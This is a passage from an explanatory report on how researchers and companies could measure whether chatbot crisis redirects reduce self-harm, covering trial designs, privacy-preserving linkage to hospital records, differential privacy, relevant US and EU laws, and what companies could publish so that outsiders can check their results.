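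The Aura study didn't measure distress, and app timings can't show what a chatbot said. Researchers could collect data on both by asking panel members to answer a monthly survey and export their chats. Members would download their chat history, delete names and anything they didn't want to share, and send the rest. The researchers could then check whether the chatbot recommended help and whether the person later reported contacting anyone. Maheux and colleagues cite evidence that young people are strongly interested in sharing their data for research on well-being.

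Donated chats can miss the most serious cases, because people may delete their worst conversations and those who have died can't donate. Exports may also leave out on-screen banners and alerts that weren't part of the model's replies. Comparing donors whose chatbot recommended help with donors whose chatbot didn't would again be subject to selection bias.

Surveys that don't collect chat logs are cheaper, but they rely on respondents' memory. In a RAND survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had sought mental-health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the 1,727 people invited, 1,009 took part (AJMC, 2026), so only about 190 respondents had used a chatbot this way, which is too few to compare one product with another. In another survey, cited by a speaker quoted in Crisis Now, 41% of young people who used AI for their mental health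 didn't report that it had encouraged them to get professional help. A repeated survey could track that share as products change, though some people will have forgotten a referral and others won't have needed one.

#### Adding a randomised invitation

Outsiders can turn a panel into an experiment by randomising something that doesn't need the company's permission. For example, they could help a randomly chosen half of the adult members set up Trusted Contact. Walking people through the steps on a video call should get far more of them to enrol than an in-app message would, so the trial would need fewer participants.

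Suppose half of the invited members enrol and nobody else does. If 40% of people would normally talk to someone about their feelings in a given month, and enrolling raises that to 60%, then 50% of the invited group will do so, compared with 40% of the comparison group. Detecting that difference takes about 385 people per group, which a university could manage. The invitation call itself might prompt some of the conversations, so the comparison group should get a call of the same length about something else, such as privacy settings. The trial would be far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

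### Laboratory trials of response style

Researchers can also build a chatbot on a company's model through its developer interface and control what it says. They could randomly give volunteers one of three replies to a message about distress: a helpline number alone, a sympathetic reply with the number, or that reply plus a question about what makes it hard to call. They would then measure whether people opened the helpline link, kept talking or felt dismissed.

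Such trials can be small. If 30% of volunteers felt dismissed by the number alone and 20% by the sympathetic reply, about 290 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Trials can also isolate a single choice, such as whether the chatbot keeps talking after it gives the number. South First quotes an Indian student who described a chatbot's safety message as "like being cut off when I needed to continue." A trial could show whether that reaction is common and whether it goes away when the chatbot keeps talking.

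Results from volunteers who imagine being suicidal may not apply to people in crisis. The volunteers can say which reply they would prefer, but they are calm, know they are in a study, and can promise to call without having to do it. Even people with real suicidal thoughts may not act on what they say, as in the Dutch helpline trial. Researchers should therefore record actions, such as opening a chat with a counsellor, and give little weight to stated intentions.

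Laboratory sessions are also short. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for months may feel rejected when it redirects them, while a volunteer who started using one ten minutes ago may not care. The test chatbot will also lack the consumer app's memory, banners and other features.

Researchers can narrow the gap by recruiting people with recent suicidal thoughts, as the ResourceBot study did. Clinicians should be available during the study. Researchers can also check whether the effect changes with distress. Suppose the question about barriers raises use of the helpline link by 6 percentage points among the least distressed volunteers, 4 points in the middle group and 1 point among the most distressed. This trend, which the encouraging average would hide, would suggest that the question does little or nothing for someone in an acute crisis. If the effect were equally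 large in all three groups, the case for testing the question in a real product would be stronger.

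## Linking chats to real-world outcomes without exposing users

A trial in a real product needs information that no single organisation has. The company has records of who saw a crisis redirect, while hospitals, helplines and death registries have records of what happened to people afterwards. The company shouldn't send a hospital a list of users whose messages suggested suicidal thoughts, and the hospital shouldn't send back a list of patients who harmed themselves. Evaluators need only the number of people in each trial group and how many of them came to harm.

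Researchers have linked data from a technology company to public records before. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised test of reminders to vote, which Facebook ran on the day of the 2012 US presidential election. The researchers matched 15 million users to voting records in 13 states by exact name, state and date of birth. Facebook had assigned about 14.5 million of these users to get reminders both in a banner and in their news feed, and 150,000 to get neither. The reminders raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The interval included zero until the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, so linking records from before a study can also help.

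Researchers can also link platform data to deaths. *Online social integration is associated with reduced mortality risk* (Hobbs, Burke and colleagues, 2016) compared 12.7 million Californian Facebook profiles with the state's death records, which include the cause of death. The study was observational, so it can't show whether Facebook affects how long people live, but it did match a platform's data to records of suicides.

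Chatbot accounts may be harder to match because many contain little more than an email address. If matching finds only 70% of the harms in each group, a true 10% reduction still looks like 10%, but the study needs about 1.4 times as many people. False matches add unrelated harms to both groups, which makes the reduction look smaller than it is.

There are four main ways to make the link, and they differ in who learns what.

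| Approach | What the company learns | What the hospital learns | Who sees linked individual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented cohort | Who joined, and the published results | Which patients joined | The research team |
| Trusted third party | Group totals | Group totals | The research team, without names |
| Encrypted matching | Totals, including the size of the overlap | Totals, including the size of the overlap | Nobody |
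| Totals only | Published totals | Published totals | Nobody |

### A cohort that has consented

The simplest approach is for the company to invite users to join a study. Those who agree give the research team their name, date of birth and permission to obtain their medical records from hospitals. The company then randomly assigns them to groups and tells the team who was in which group and when the redirect fired or would have fired. The team learns a great deal about each participant, but the company doesn't need to see any medical information.

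Rates of consent to data linkage range from 19.0% to 96.5% in the studies cited by *Linking Survey and Twitter Data*. In *Consenting to health record linkage*, a British study, about 40% of 13,454 adults agreed. At that rate, a study that needs 56,000 high-risk people would have to invite 140,000. If those who agree are at lower risk, with 3% rather than 5% attempting suicide, the study would need about 96,000 participants and 240,000 invitations.

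People may be more willing to share their data with researchers when they are already receiving care. The review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* includes a study in a US emergency department where about 70% of 1,432 social media users let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. But the researchers excluded anyone under 18 and patients with severe trauma or other severe illness, according to *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, which describes the recruitment. A study of suicide risk with the same exclusions would miss many of the people it most needs to include.

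Matching people to their records can work well once they have consented. *Improved data linkage in the Extended Cohort for E-health, Environment and DNA* reports that a British health study correctly linked 93% of consenting participants to their primary care records. Researchers can even link data this way without the company's help. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, researchers combined voting records with data from a tool that recorded the advertisements volunteers saw. Volunteers in a chatbot panel could similarly let researchers link their donated chats to hospital records.

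### A trusted third party

If asking every user for consent isn't practical, an independent linkage centre can match the records by name without seeing the outcomes, and a separate research team can analyse the outcomes with the names removed.

1. The company gives each user a random study number. It sends the centre the numbers with names and dates of birth, but nothing from the chats.
2. The hospital does the same for its patients, with random numbers of its own.
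3. The centre finds the people who appear on both lists. It sends the research team only the pairs of matching numbers, and then deletes the names.
4. The company sends the team each study number with the person's group and trigger date. The hospital sends its own numbers with any visits for self-harm.
5. The team joins the two sets of data and publishes the totals.

The pseudonyms don't protect anyone if being on a list is revealing. If a company sent the centre a list of only the users who had triggered the redirect, the centre would know that everyone on it might be suicidal. The company should send a much larger list that includes users who never triggered the redirect, and tell only the research team which ones did. The hospital should likewise include patients who came in for other reasons.

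OpenAI has already used a similar arrangement to study how people in different jobs use ChatGPT (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). According to a Harvard summary, an outside vendor held the data in a "data clean room", where the researchers could run only pre-approved queries and see only totals. Each total had to cover at least 100 users (UNU, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). A clean room could hold hospital records instead, but the hospitals would have to agree and the vendor would need much stricter safeguards.

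### Matching under encryption

The advertising industry has a way to avoid the third party. An advertiser wants to know how many people who saw its ad later bought something, but the website has a record of who saw the ad and the shop has a record of who bought the product. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes the system Google used for several years to answer this question.

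The system uses private set intersection, which finds the overlap between two lists without revealing who is in it. Hashing email addresses, which means scrambling them with a public formula, wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them the same way and compare the results. In Google's system, each party also applies a secret key, and the result is the same whichever key is applied first.

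As a toy example, suppose the public formula turns someone's email address into the number 5. The company's key is 3 and the hospital's is 7. Each party applies its key by raising the number to the power of that key and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The result is 14 in either order, since 5 becomes 10 and then 14 if the company goes first, or 17 and then 14 if the hospital does. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the address.

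To study a redirect, the two parties would do the following:

1. The company applies its key to every user's address, shuffles the results and sends them to the hospital.
2. The hospital applies its own key to these, shuffles them again and sends them back. It also sends its patients' addresses, locked with its key, each with an encrypted 1 for a self-harm visit or 0 for none.
3. The company applies its key to the patients' addresses. Anyone on both lists now has the same doubly locked number on each, so the company can count the matches. It adds up the encrypted 1s and 0s for these people without being able to read them.
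4. The company sends the encrypted total to the hospital, which decrypts it.

Both parties learn how many people are on both lists, and the hospital learns how many of those people had a self-harm visit, a number it can then publish. One variant of the system gives a separate total for each segment of the company's list, so a single run could cover both the redirect group and the holdout.

This costs little. Ion and colleagues estimate that 1,000 runs a day, with about 100,000 entries on each side, cost 84 cents in total. The study with 28,000 high-risk people per group would fit in one run.

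Meta's version can do more of the analysis under encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (Movahedi, Case and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which one party knows each person's randomised group and the other knows the outcomes. When someone in the comparison group could have seen an ad, the company records the time, as in trigger logging. The system then counts only purchases after that time. For a redirect, it could count only hospital visits after a user's first trigger, without either party learning who had such a visit.

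Movahedi and colleagues tested the calculation on 500 million rows of artificial data. It took 4 hours and 12 minutes and cost an estimated $1,600. They also discuss medical trials as a possible use, so the main obstacles to using it to measure safety features are probably legal approval and getting hospitals to take part.

Both systems assume that each party follows the rules but may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A dishonest company could run the calculation twice, adding one person to its list the second time. If the total rose by one, it would know that this person had been to hospital for self-harm. The parties should therefore agree on the lists in advance, limit the number of runs and add noise to the results.

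During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google's phone software warned people who had been near someone infected, and a related method measured whether those warnings worked. Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* explains that phones split each piece of data between two servers run by different organisations. For example, a phone could split a 1 into 640 and −639 and send one number to each server. Neither number reveals the original value, but each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums combined give the correct total. A chatbot company could use this method in follow-up surveys to learn how many people felt dismissed by a redirect without seeing anyone's answer.

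### Publishing totals only

The fourth approach links data by place rather than by person. A company that releases a feature area by area, as in the staggered rollout described earlier, can publish the release dates, and anyone can compare them with health agencies' monthly figures for self-harm visits. Neither the company nor the agencies learn anything about individuals from each other, but the measured effect is diluted.

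Companies can also publish totals from their own data. OpenAI does this through a project called Signals, but *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated in October, covers only who uses ChatGPT and for what. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the project in February, it said that it excluded users with a stated age under 18 and those who had opted out of having their data used for training. Totals with the same exclusions couldn't be used to evaluate protections for teenagers.

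Some systems publish summaries of what people discuss. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations, and AI models remove personal details and check the summaries. *Urania* (2025) calls these protections heuristic because they have no mathematical guarantee, and proposes an alternative that has one. Removing names isn't enough to anonymize the conversations themselves. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent correctly named one person from ChatGPT conversations after researchers had masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent chose from at most 12 possible users, and finding one among millions would be far harder. Even so, researchers linking chats to hospital records should receive the date a safety feature was triggered and the user's group, while the text stays with the company.

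### Differential privacy and rare events

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to published figures. The noise must be large enough that nobody can tell whether any one person's data was included. For every possible result:

probability of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including or leaving out one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 0.1, at most 1.1 times. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

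The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to choose the noise:

published count = true count + noise, where the probability of noise x is proportional to e^(−|x| ÷ b), and b = sensitivity ÷ ε

The sensitivity is the most that one person can change the count, which is 1 if each person counts at most once. Suppose the true count is 50 without a certain patient and 51 with them, and the hospital publishes 53. The hospital must have added noise of 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. At ε = 1, noise of 2 is 2.7 times as likely as noise of 3, which is the most that this ε allows.

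The standard deviation of this noise is 1.41 × b. Suppose a study records 50 harms in the holdout group and 40 in the redirect group, and publishes one noisy count for each. At ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(1.41² + 1.41²), or 2. This hardly matters, because chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of √(50 + 40), or about 9.5. At ε = 0.1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 20, twice the observed difference of 10.

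| Harms in the two groups | Difference | Variation from chance | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 and 4 (one of ten subgroups) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,420 and 1,278 | 142 | 52 | 2 | 20 |

The noise depends on how much one person can change the count, so it stays the same regardless of the study's size. The last row shows the earlier study designed to detect a 10% fall in suicide attempts. Even at ε = 0.1, that study would need only about 13% more people to make up for the noise. The 50-and-40 study is inconclusive even without noise, because a difference of 10 is close to what chance alone would produce.

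Privacy noise matters more in subgroups. Splitting the 90 harms into ten age groups leaves each group with about five harms in one arm and four in the other, but every group gets as much noise as the whole study did. At ε = 1, the noise in one subgroup is then two-thirds as large as the variation from chance. Adding the ten groups back together doesn't help, because their combined noise has a standard deviation of 6.3, compared with 2 when the study isn't split.

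Overlapping subgroups make this worse. When a company publishes separate tables by age, sex, state and month, the same person appears in all of them, and each table reveals a little more about that person. The values of ε add up, so a total ε of 1 split evenly across ten tables leaves 0.1 for each. The study's main result should therefore get most of the available ε, and the evaluators should choose any subgroups in advance.

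In the first version of OpenAI's Signals data, a single message could affect 21 sets of figures, so OpenAI added more noise than any one of them would have needed. It set ε at 2 and used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. The privacy guarantee applies to each message, so it is weaker for someone who wrote many. That may be acceptable for figures on how often people ask for help with writing, but in a study of self-harm the guarantee has to cover all of a person's data.

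### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A classifier score for suicide risk probably counts as health data, because it is an inference about a person's mental health. To use such data, a company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another legal ground, such as scientific research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards. The research rules differ between countries, so a study that is legal in one may need a different design in another.

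The GDPR still applies to anyone who can identify the people in a dataset, even if study numbers have replaced their names. In September 2025, however, the EU's highest court ruled that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify those people. In the third-party design, the ruling could reduce the research team's obligations, but the company and the linkage centre would still have to comply. The GDPR doesn't cover data on people who have died, though some countries have their own rules for it. It would still cover the study's data on everyone who survived.

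HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most hospitals, doctors and insurers, but usually not consumer chatbots. It can therefore protect what a patient tells a doctor about suicidal thoughts but not what the same patient tells ChatGPT. A hospital can release records for a study that links them to chats if the patient authorises it, or if an ethics or privacy board waives that requirement.

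Companies not covered by HIPAA still have to keep their promises to users. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the online therapy company BetterHelp for sharing customers' data with advertisers, partly by uploading hashed email addresses that Facebook could match to its own users. A study that relied on hashing alone to protect users would leave them open to the same kind of matching.

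Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect in 2024, covers health information that companies infer as well as what people disclose. Companies generally need consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service a user requested, and separate consent to share it. Users can sue over violations. The law exempts some data from formally reviewed research with human subjects, which is another reason to have an outside ethics board. Nevada's similar law doesn't let individuals sue.

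#### Minors

US law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Amended rules, which services must comply with by April 2026, also prohibit keeping that information indefinitely. Most users of ChatGPT's teen version are 13 or older, but federally regulated research on anyone under 18 usually needs a parent's permission and the young person's agreement, unless an ethics board waives them. Each EU country sets its own age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to an online service using their data.

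#### Deletion and retention

Death and hospital records can arrive more than a year after someone sees a redirect. By then, the user may have deleted their account, and the company may have deleted its logs. If these deletions are more common in one group than another, they can bias the result.

Suppose 1,400 people in each group attempt suicide, so the redirect has no effect. If the redirect annoys some of them, 10% of those in the redirect group might delete their accounts, compared with 2% in the holdout. The study would then find 1,260 attempts in the redirect group and 1,372 in the holdout, an apparent reduction of 8%.

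To avoid this, as soon as someone enters the study, the company could send their identifying details and study number to the linkage centre, and their group and trigger date to the research team. It could then delete the chats on the normal schedule. Participants would need to know how long the centre and the team would keep this small record, and whether deleting their account would remove it. The GDPR allows researchers to refuse a deletion request if deleting the data would seriously damage the study, but this won't reassure someone who thought their data was gone.

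### Two opposite claims about privacy

Studies of real-world harm are possible under privacy rules, as the Facebook mortality study shows. Three outside bodies approved it: a university ethics board and two California committees, one for research on people and one for vital records. The university's board waived consent because the data already existed, and Hobbs and colleagues analysed it without names. State health-data laws have become stricter since then, and a board may be less willing to waive consent for an experiment that withholds a redirect. Privacy rules can make a study slower and more expensive. They also rule out some designs, such as sending a hospital the names of flagged users, but leave several others open.

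Totals alone can still reveal information about individual users. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier project by the Facebook voting researchers, who wanted to study users' voting without matching individual records. They randomly sorted people into groups of about five, gave Facebook only the number of voters in each group, and then repeated this with new groups. People who had voted were, on average, in groups with slightly more voters, so the totals gradually revealed who had voted. With up to 100 rounds in California, the method was about 95% accurate.

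The researchers wanted that accuracy so they could estimate each person's behaviour. But anyone who obtained enough overlapping totals about self-harm could do the same. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, which also combine many people's conversations. Totals are much safer than individual records if each covers many people, the number of queries is limited and the published figures include noise.

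### Whether people confide less when they know

Even a study that leaks no data could do harm by making people afraid to talk. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, five participants said they avoided using ChatGPT for some tasks because of privacy concerns, and others removed personal details before pasting in text. Someone who learns that researchers may link their chats to hospital records might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and would then never see the redirect.

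If the notice has the same effect on both groups, the comparison between them is still fair. But fewer people in the study would trigger the redirect, and the missing ones might be those who most fear hospital treatment or the police. Keeping the study secret would avoid this only until someone found out, which could damage trust among far more users.

Before starting the study, a company could test whether its notice discourages people from sending messages that trigger the classifier. It could show the proposed study notice to a random half of a trial group and a general notice about privacy settings to the other half, then compare how many people in each half trigger the classifier. If 2% would normally do so over the period, detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 73,000 people per half. If fewer people trigger the classifier after seeing the study notice, the notice most likely discouraged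 them, and the company should change it or limit the study to people who have explicitly agreed to take part.

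## What companies could publish so that outsiders can check

A company that completes a study like this can keep the results to itself. Several US states will soon require chatbot companies to publish some data, mostly the number of times their products referred users to crisis services. Nobody can tell from that number whether users came to less harm.

### What the rules require now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online. The report may include nothing else, so a company that wanted to disclose its classifier's error rates would have to publish them elsewhere.

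Under the law, companies count referrals rather than people. Suppose 1,000 users each write ten worrying messages in an evening. A company whose chatbot shows a banner after each of these messages will report 10,000 referrals, while one whose chatbot hides the banner for two hours after it first appears may report 1,000. The law also doesn't specify whether to count only users in California, so two companies could report very different numbers for the same behaviour.

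Oregon and Washington adapted the California law so that companies post their reports online instead of sending them to a state agency, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Like the California law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to report only the number of referrals and the details of the protocol. In *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, the crisis-line charity Lines for Life welcomes the reporting as a way to "measure the real-world impact of these safeguards", but referral counts can't measure that impact.

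New York's law requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It has no reporting requirement (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*), so companies don't have to report activity counts or effects.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 243 that would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, undergo regular outside audits and publish summaries of the audits. The final law includes none of these requirements. Reports of how often suicidal thoughts came up would at least have let outsiders calculate referrals per detected case.

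#### California's newer law

In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The law applies to companion chatbots that allow users under 18, and its definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

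California's SB 1119 is the only US law on companion chatbots that requires independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Auditors must document the tests that a company ran to find out whether its protections work (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). No other state law described here comes as close to requiring evidence of effects. But a company could meet this requirement by testing its protections in scripted conversations, because the law doesn't require it to measure harm or compare users with and without a feature.

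The public will also learn little from the audits, because companies need only post a high-level summary. The attorney general needs a specific reason to request the full report and must keep it confidential. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and most will then take place every two years.

*SB 1119* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier, much more open version of the bill. That version included annual audits, a yearly public report by the attorney general and a way for qualified researchers to obtain anonymised audit data, none of which is in the final text.

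Colorado may give companies a reason to test whether their safeguards work, without requiring them to publish anything. In August 2026, its attorney general proposed rules for judging whether a company had taken reasonable measures to protect minors, for example from a chatbot that simulates emotional dependence. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the factors include how effective the safeguards are and how well the company tests and monitors them.

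#### The European Union and the FTC

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering effects. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the report. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request these companies' internal data through a national regulator, including data for assessing whether measures against serious risks work. Those risks include harm to mental well-being, so a researcher could ask for data on a crisis redirect if the Act covers the product.

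That is less certain for chatbots. The extra duties apply to search engines and to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot may not count as either. ChatGPT's search function has enough EU users to qualify as a large search engine, but most conversations about suicide aren't searches. The case for applying the duties is probably stronger for Meta AI within Facebook or Instagram, because the Act already covers both platforms.

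The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information that no law requires companies to publish. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to young people before and after release. The orders covered effects, but the companies send their answers to the FTC rather than publishing them.

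In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those documents could include unpublished experiments, but only ones the companies have already run.

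### Proposals to disclose experiments

The most detailed proposal is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of experts on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a feed. It calls on platforms to run holdout experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months, and to publish the combined results after an independent audit. Platforms would also have to measure and disclose harm to groups at particular risk.

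A permanent holdout, a group that never gets the feature, would work well for break reminders, whose effect may fade as teenagers get used to them. If 2.0% of teenagers without reminders use a chatbot late at night on most days, a holdout of 100,000 could detect a fall to about 1.88% among several million teenagers with reminders. Withholding crisis redirects for a year is much harder to justify, so companies could publish long-term comparisons between two versions of the redirect, or results from a narrow band of scores where chance decides who sees it.

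Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires social media platforms to disclose information about experiments on their users. A legislature could create a similar requirement for chatbots, which the Minnesota law was not written for.

OpenAI's Signals project, described earlier, shows that a company can regularly publish totals from a very large product without releasing conversations. Anyone can download the figures and read the methodology. The project doesn't cover protection features.

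### A publication record for one feature

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its crisis redirect could publish one record for it and update the record whenever something changes. The table shows what the record should contain, with invented entries.

| Item | Example | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Banner with a local helpline, shown below the chatbot's reply | Separate its effect from that of the reply |
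| Versions | Classifier 4.1 with a threshold of 0.80 from 3 March; classifier 4.2 from 9 June | See whether a sudden change came from the software |
| Rollout | Ten regions on 3 March and ten on 1 June, in random order | Run a difference-in-differences analysis |
| Scores near the threshold | Users and outcomes for each step of 0.01 between 0.75 and 0.85 | Run a regression discontinuity |
| Error rates | Catches 80% of true cases; 60% of flags are correct | Correct counts that depend on the classifier |
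| Triggers in both groups | 20,350 with the redirect and 20,400 in the holdout | Check the random assignment |
| Outcomes | Number of people and events for every planned outcome, with 95% confidence intervals | Recalculate the effect |
| Unwanted effects | People who felt dismissed or had an unwanted police visit | Compare benefits with harms |
| Missing data | People without an outcome in each group, and why | Test whether they could change the result |
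| Analysis plan | Registered on 1 February, with every later change dated | See whether the company switched outcomes |

Some of these figures would cover so few people that the company would have to combine them or add noise to protect privacy. It could give exact figures to approved researchers.

Any published count needs a precise definition. If a child seems to be in imminent danger, Adam's Law lets a company either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A total for "crisis responses" could combine the two, even though one might help and the other do harm.

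#### Why error rates and dates matter

Suppose a company launches a break reminder and reports that crisis messages then fell from 150 to 120 per 100,000 users a week. Its record shows that it also changed the classifier that week. An outsider can correct for this:

true cases = flagged cases × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of true cases caught

If 60% of flags were correct under both versions, but the old classifier caught 80% of true cases and the new one only 64%, the corrected figures are:

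- before: 150 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 112.5
- after: 120 × 0.60 ÷ 0.64 = 112.5

Nothing changed except the classifier's ability to detect crisis messages.

To estimate the share of true cases caught, clinicians have to label some messages that the classifier did not flag. Most of these are harmless. If one in 1,000 is a true case, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about five. The company could label more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weight the results by how often each score occurs. An outsider should draw the sample so the company can't choose easy messages.

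### Recomputing a result

Suppose the company announces that its redirect reduced emergency visits for self-harm by 10%. It planned two groups of equal size and publishes these figures, which are invented for this example.

| | Holdout | Redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the redirect, or would have | 20,400 | 20,350 |
| Included in the analysis | 20,000 | 18,500 |
| Emergency visit for self-harm within 90 days | 1,000 | 833 |
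| Share of those included | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The first step is to recalculate the effect. The difference between the shares is −0.5 percentage points, which is indeed a tenth of 5%. The 95% confidence interval is:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p1(1−p1)/n1 + p2(1−p2)/n2]

Here p1 and p2 are the shares in the two groups, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of people included. The interval runs from a 0.92-point reduction to a 0.07-point reduction. Since it excludes zero, the company has done the arithmetic correctly.

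The second step is to check the group sizes. For two groups that should be equal, a simple test is:

z = (n1 − n2) ÷ √(n1 + n2)

If the two groups differ in size only by chance, z falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. For the people who triggered the redirect or would have, z is 50 ÷ 202, or 0.25, so the assignment and the trigger logging look sound. For those included in the analysis, z is 1,500 ÷ 196, or 7.6. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, which analysts call a sample ratio mismatch.

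The analysis leaves out 400 people from the holdout (2%) and 1,850 from the redirect group (9%), so the company must have lost people from the redirect group faster. Annoyed users may have deleted their accounts, as in the earlier example.

An outsider can then calculate how much the missing people matter. Suppose 5% of the people missing from the holdout had an emergency visit, the same rate as the rest of that group. The redirect would then have no benefit if about 185 (10%) of the 1,850 people missing from its group had one. That is twice the holdout's rate, but plausible if the most distressed users were the most likely to leave. The 10% reduction in emergency visits is therefore uncertain, even though its confidence interval excludes zero.

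The outsider could not have worked any of this out from a press release that gave only the 10% figure. Doing so took eight numbers and no access to anyone's conversations.

### Selective release

Even a complete and accurate report of one experiment can mislead readers if the company chose to publish it because of the result. Suppose a company runs separate trials in ten countries of a redirect that has no effect, and chance typically moves each result by 5% in either direction. The average of all ten results would be close to zero, but the best one would, on average, show a reduction in harm of nearly 8%. Readers who saw only that trial could wrongly conclude that the redirect works.

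Registration makes it harder for a company to hide experiments. Before assigning the first user to a group, the company would file a plan with an outside registry, stating who is eligible, the main outcome, the length of follow-up and the method of analysis. It could keep these details private until the experiment ended, as long as the registry immediately showed that the experiment existed. If the registry listed ten experiments and the company published one, outsiders could see that nine were missing.

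The Dutch helpline trial shows the benefit of publishing a plan. Its protocol stated the difference the researchers expected, so readers could see that the result fell well short of it. TikTok's screen-time test had no public plan, so outsiders had to learn about its alleged measure of success from a court filing.

A company could still run an unregistered test first and then register only the experiments it expected to succeed. Large companies usually manage their experiments through software that logs each one, so an auditor could compare that log with the registry and publish the number of unregistered tests of protection features, without revealing anything about unrelated products.

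Registration also can't force a company to publish. A contract could solve this by giving independent analysts the data as soon as follow-up ended and the right to publish by a fixed date, whatever the result. The analysts could work in a secure data room like the one OpenAI used for its study of jobs. A company that could refuse queries might block those likely to embarrass it, so an outside panel should approve queries and publish the reasons for any refusal.

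### Lessons from Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-known attempt at this kind of cooperation was around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with 17 outside academics on experiments that changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Meta did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what the papers reported, but Meta's employees handled the raw data.

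The team had hoped to publish in 2021, but the first papers appeared in July 2023. The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* attributes the delay partly to extended data collection. In several experiments, changing people's feeds had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Meta could not simply have picked favourable findings afterwards, because the academics controlled the papers.

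The political scientist Michael Wagner observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for future partnerships. Meta decided whether the project would exist. Its staff also knew far more than the academics about what data the company had, and the academics couldn't ask for records they didn't know existed.

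One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual ranking around the election, which reduced how much untrustworthy news people saw. The comparison group therefore had an unusual version of Facebook, and the results might not apply at other times.

This criticism affects how readers should interpret the results, but it doesn't undermine the random assignment. The same could happen in a trial of a crisis redirect if the company made its chatbot more cautious halfway through. The redirect might appear to add little because the holdout group was already getting better replies. A dated list of versions would show readers that the chatbot had changed. A public inventory of the company's data and past experiments would also help with Wagner's concern, since researchers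 would know what to request.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

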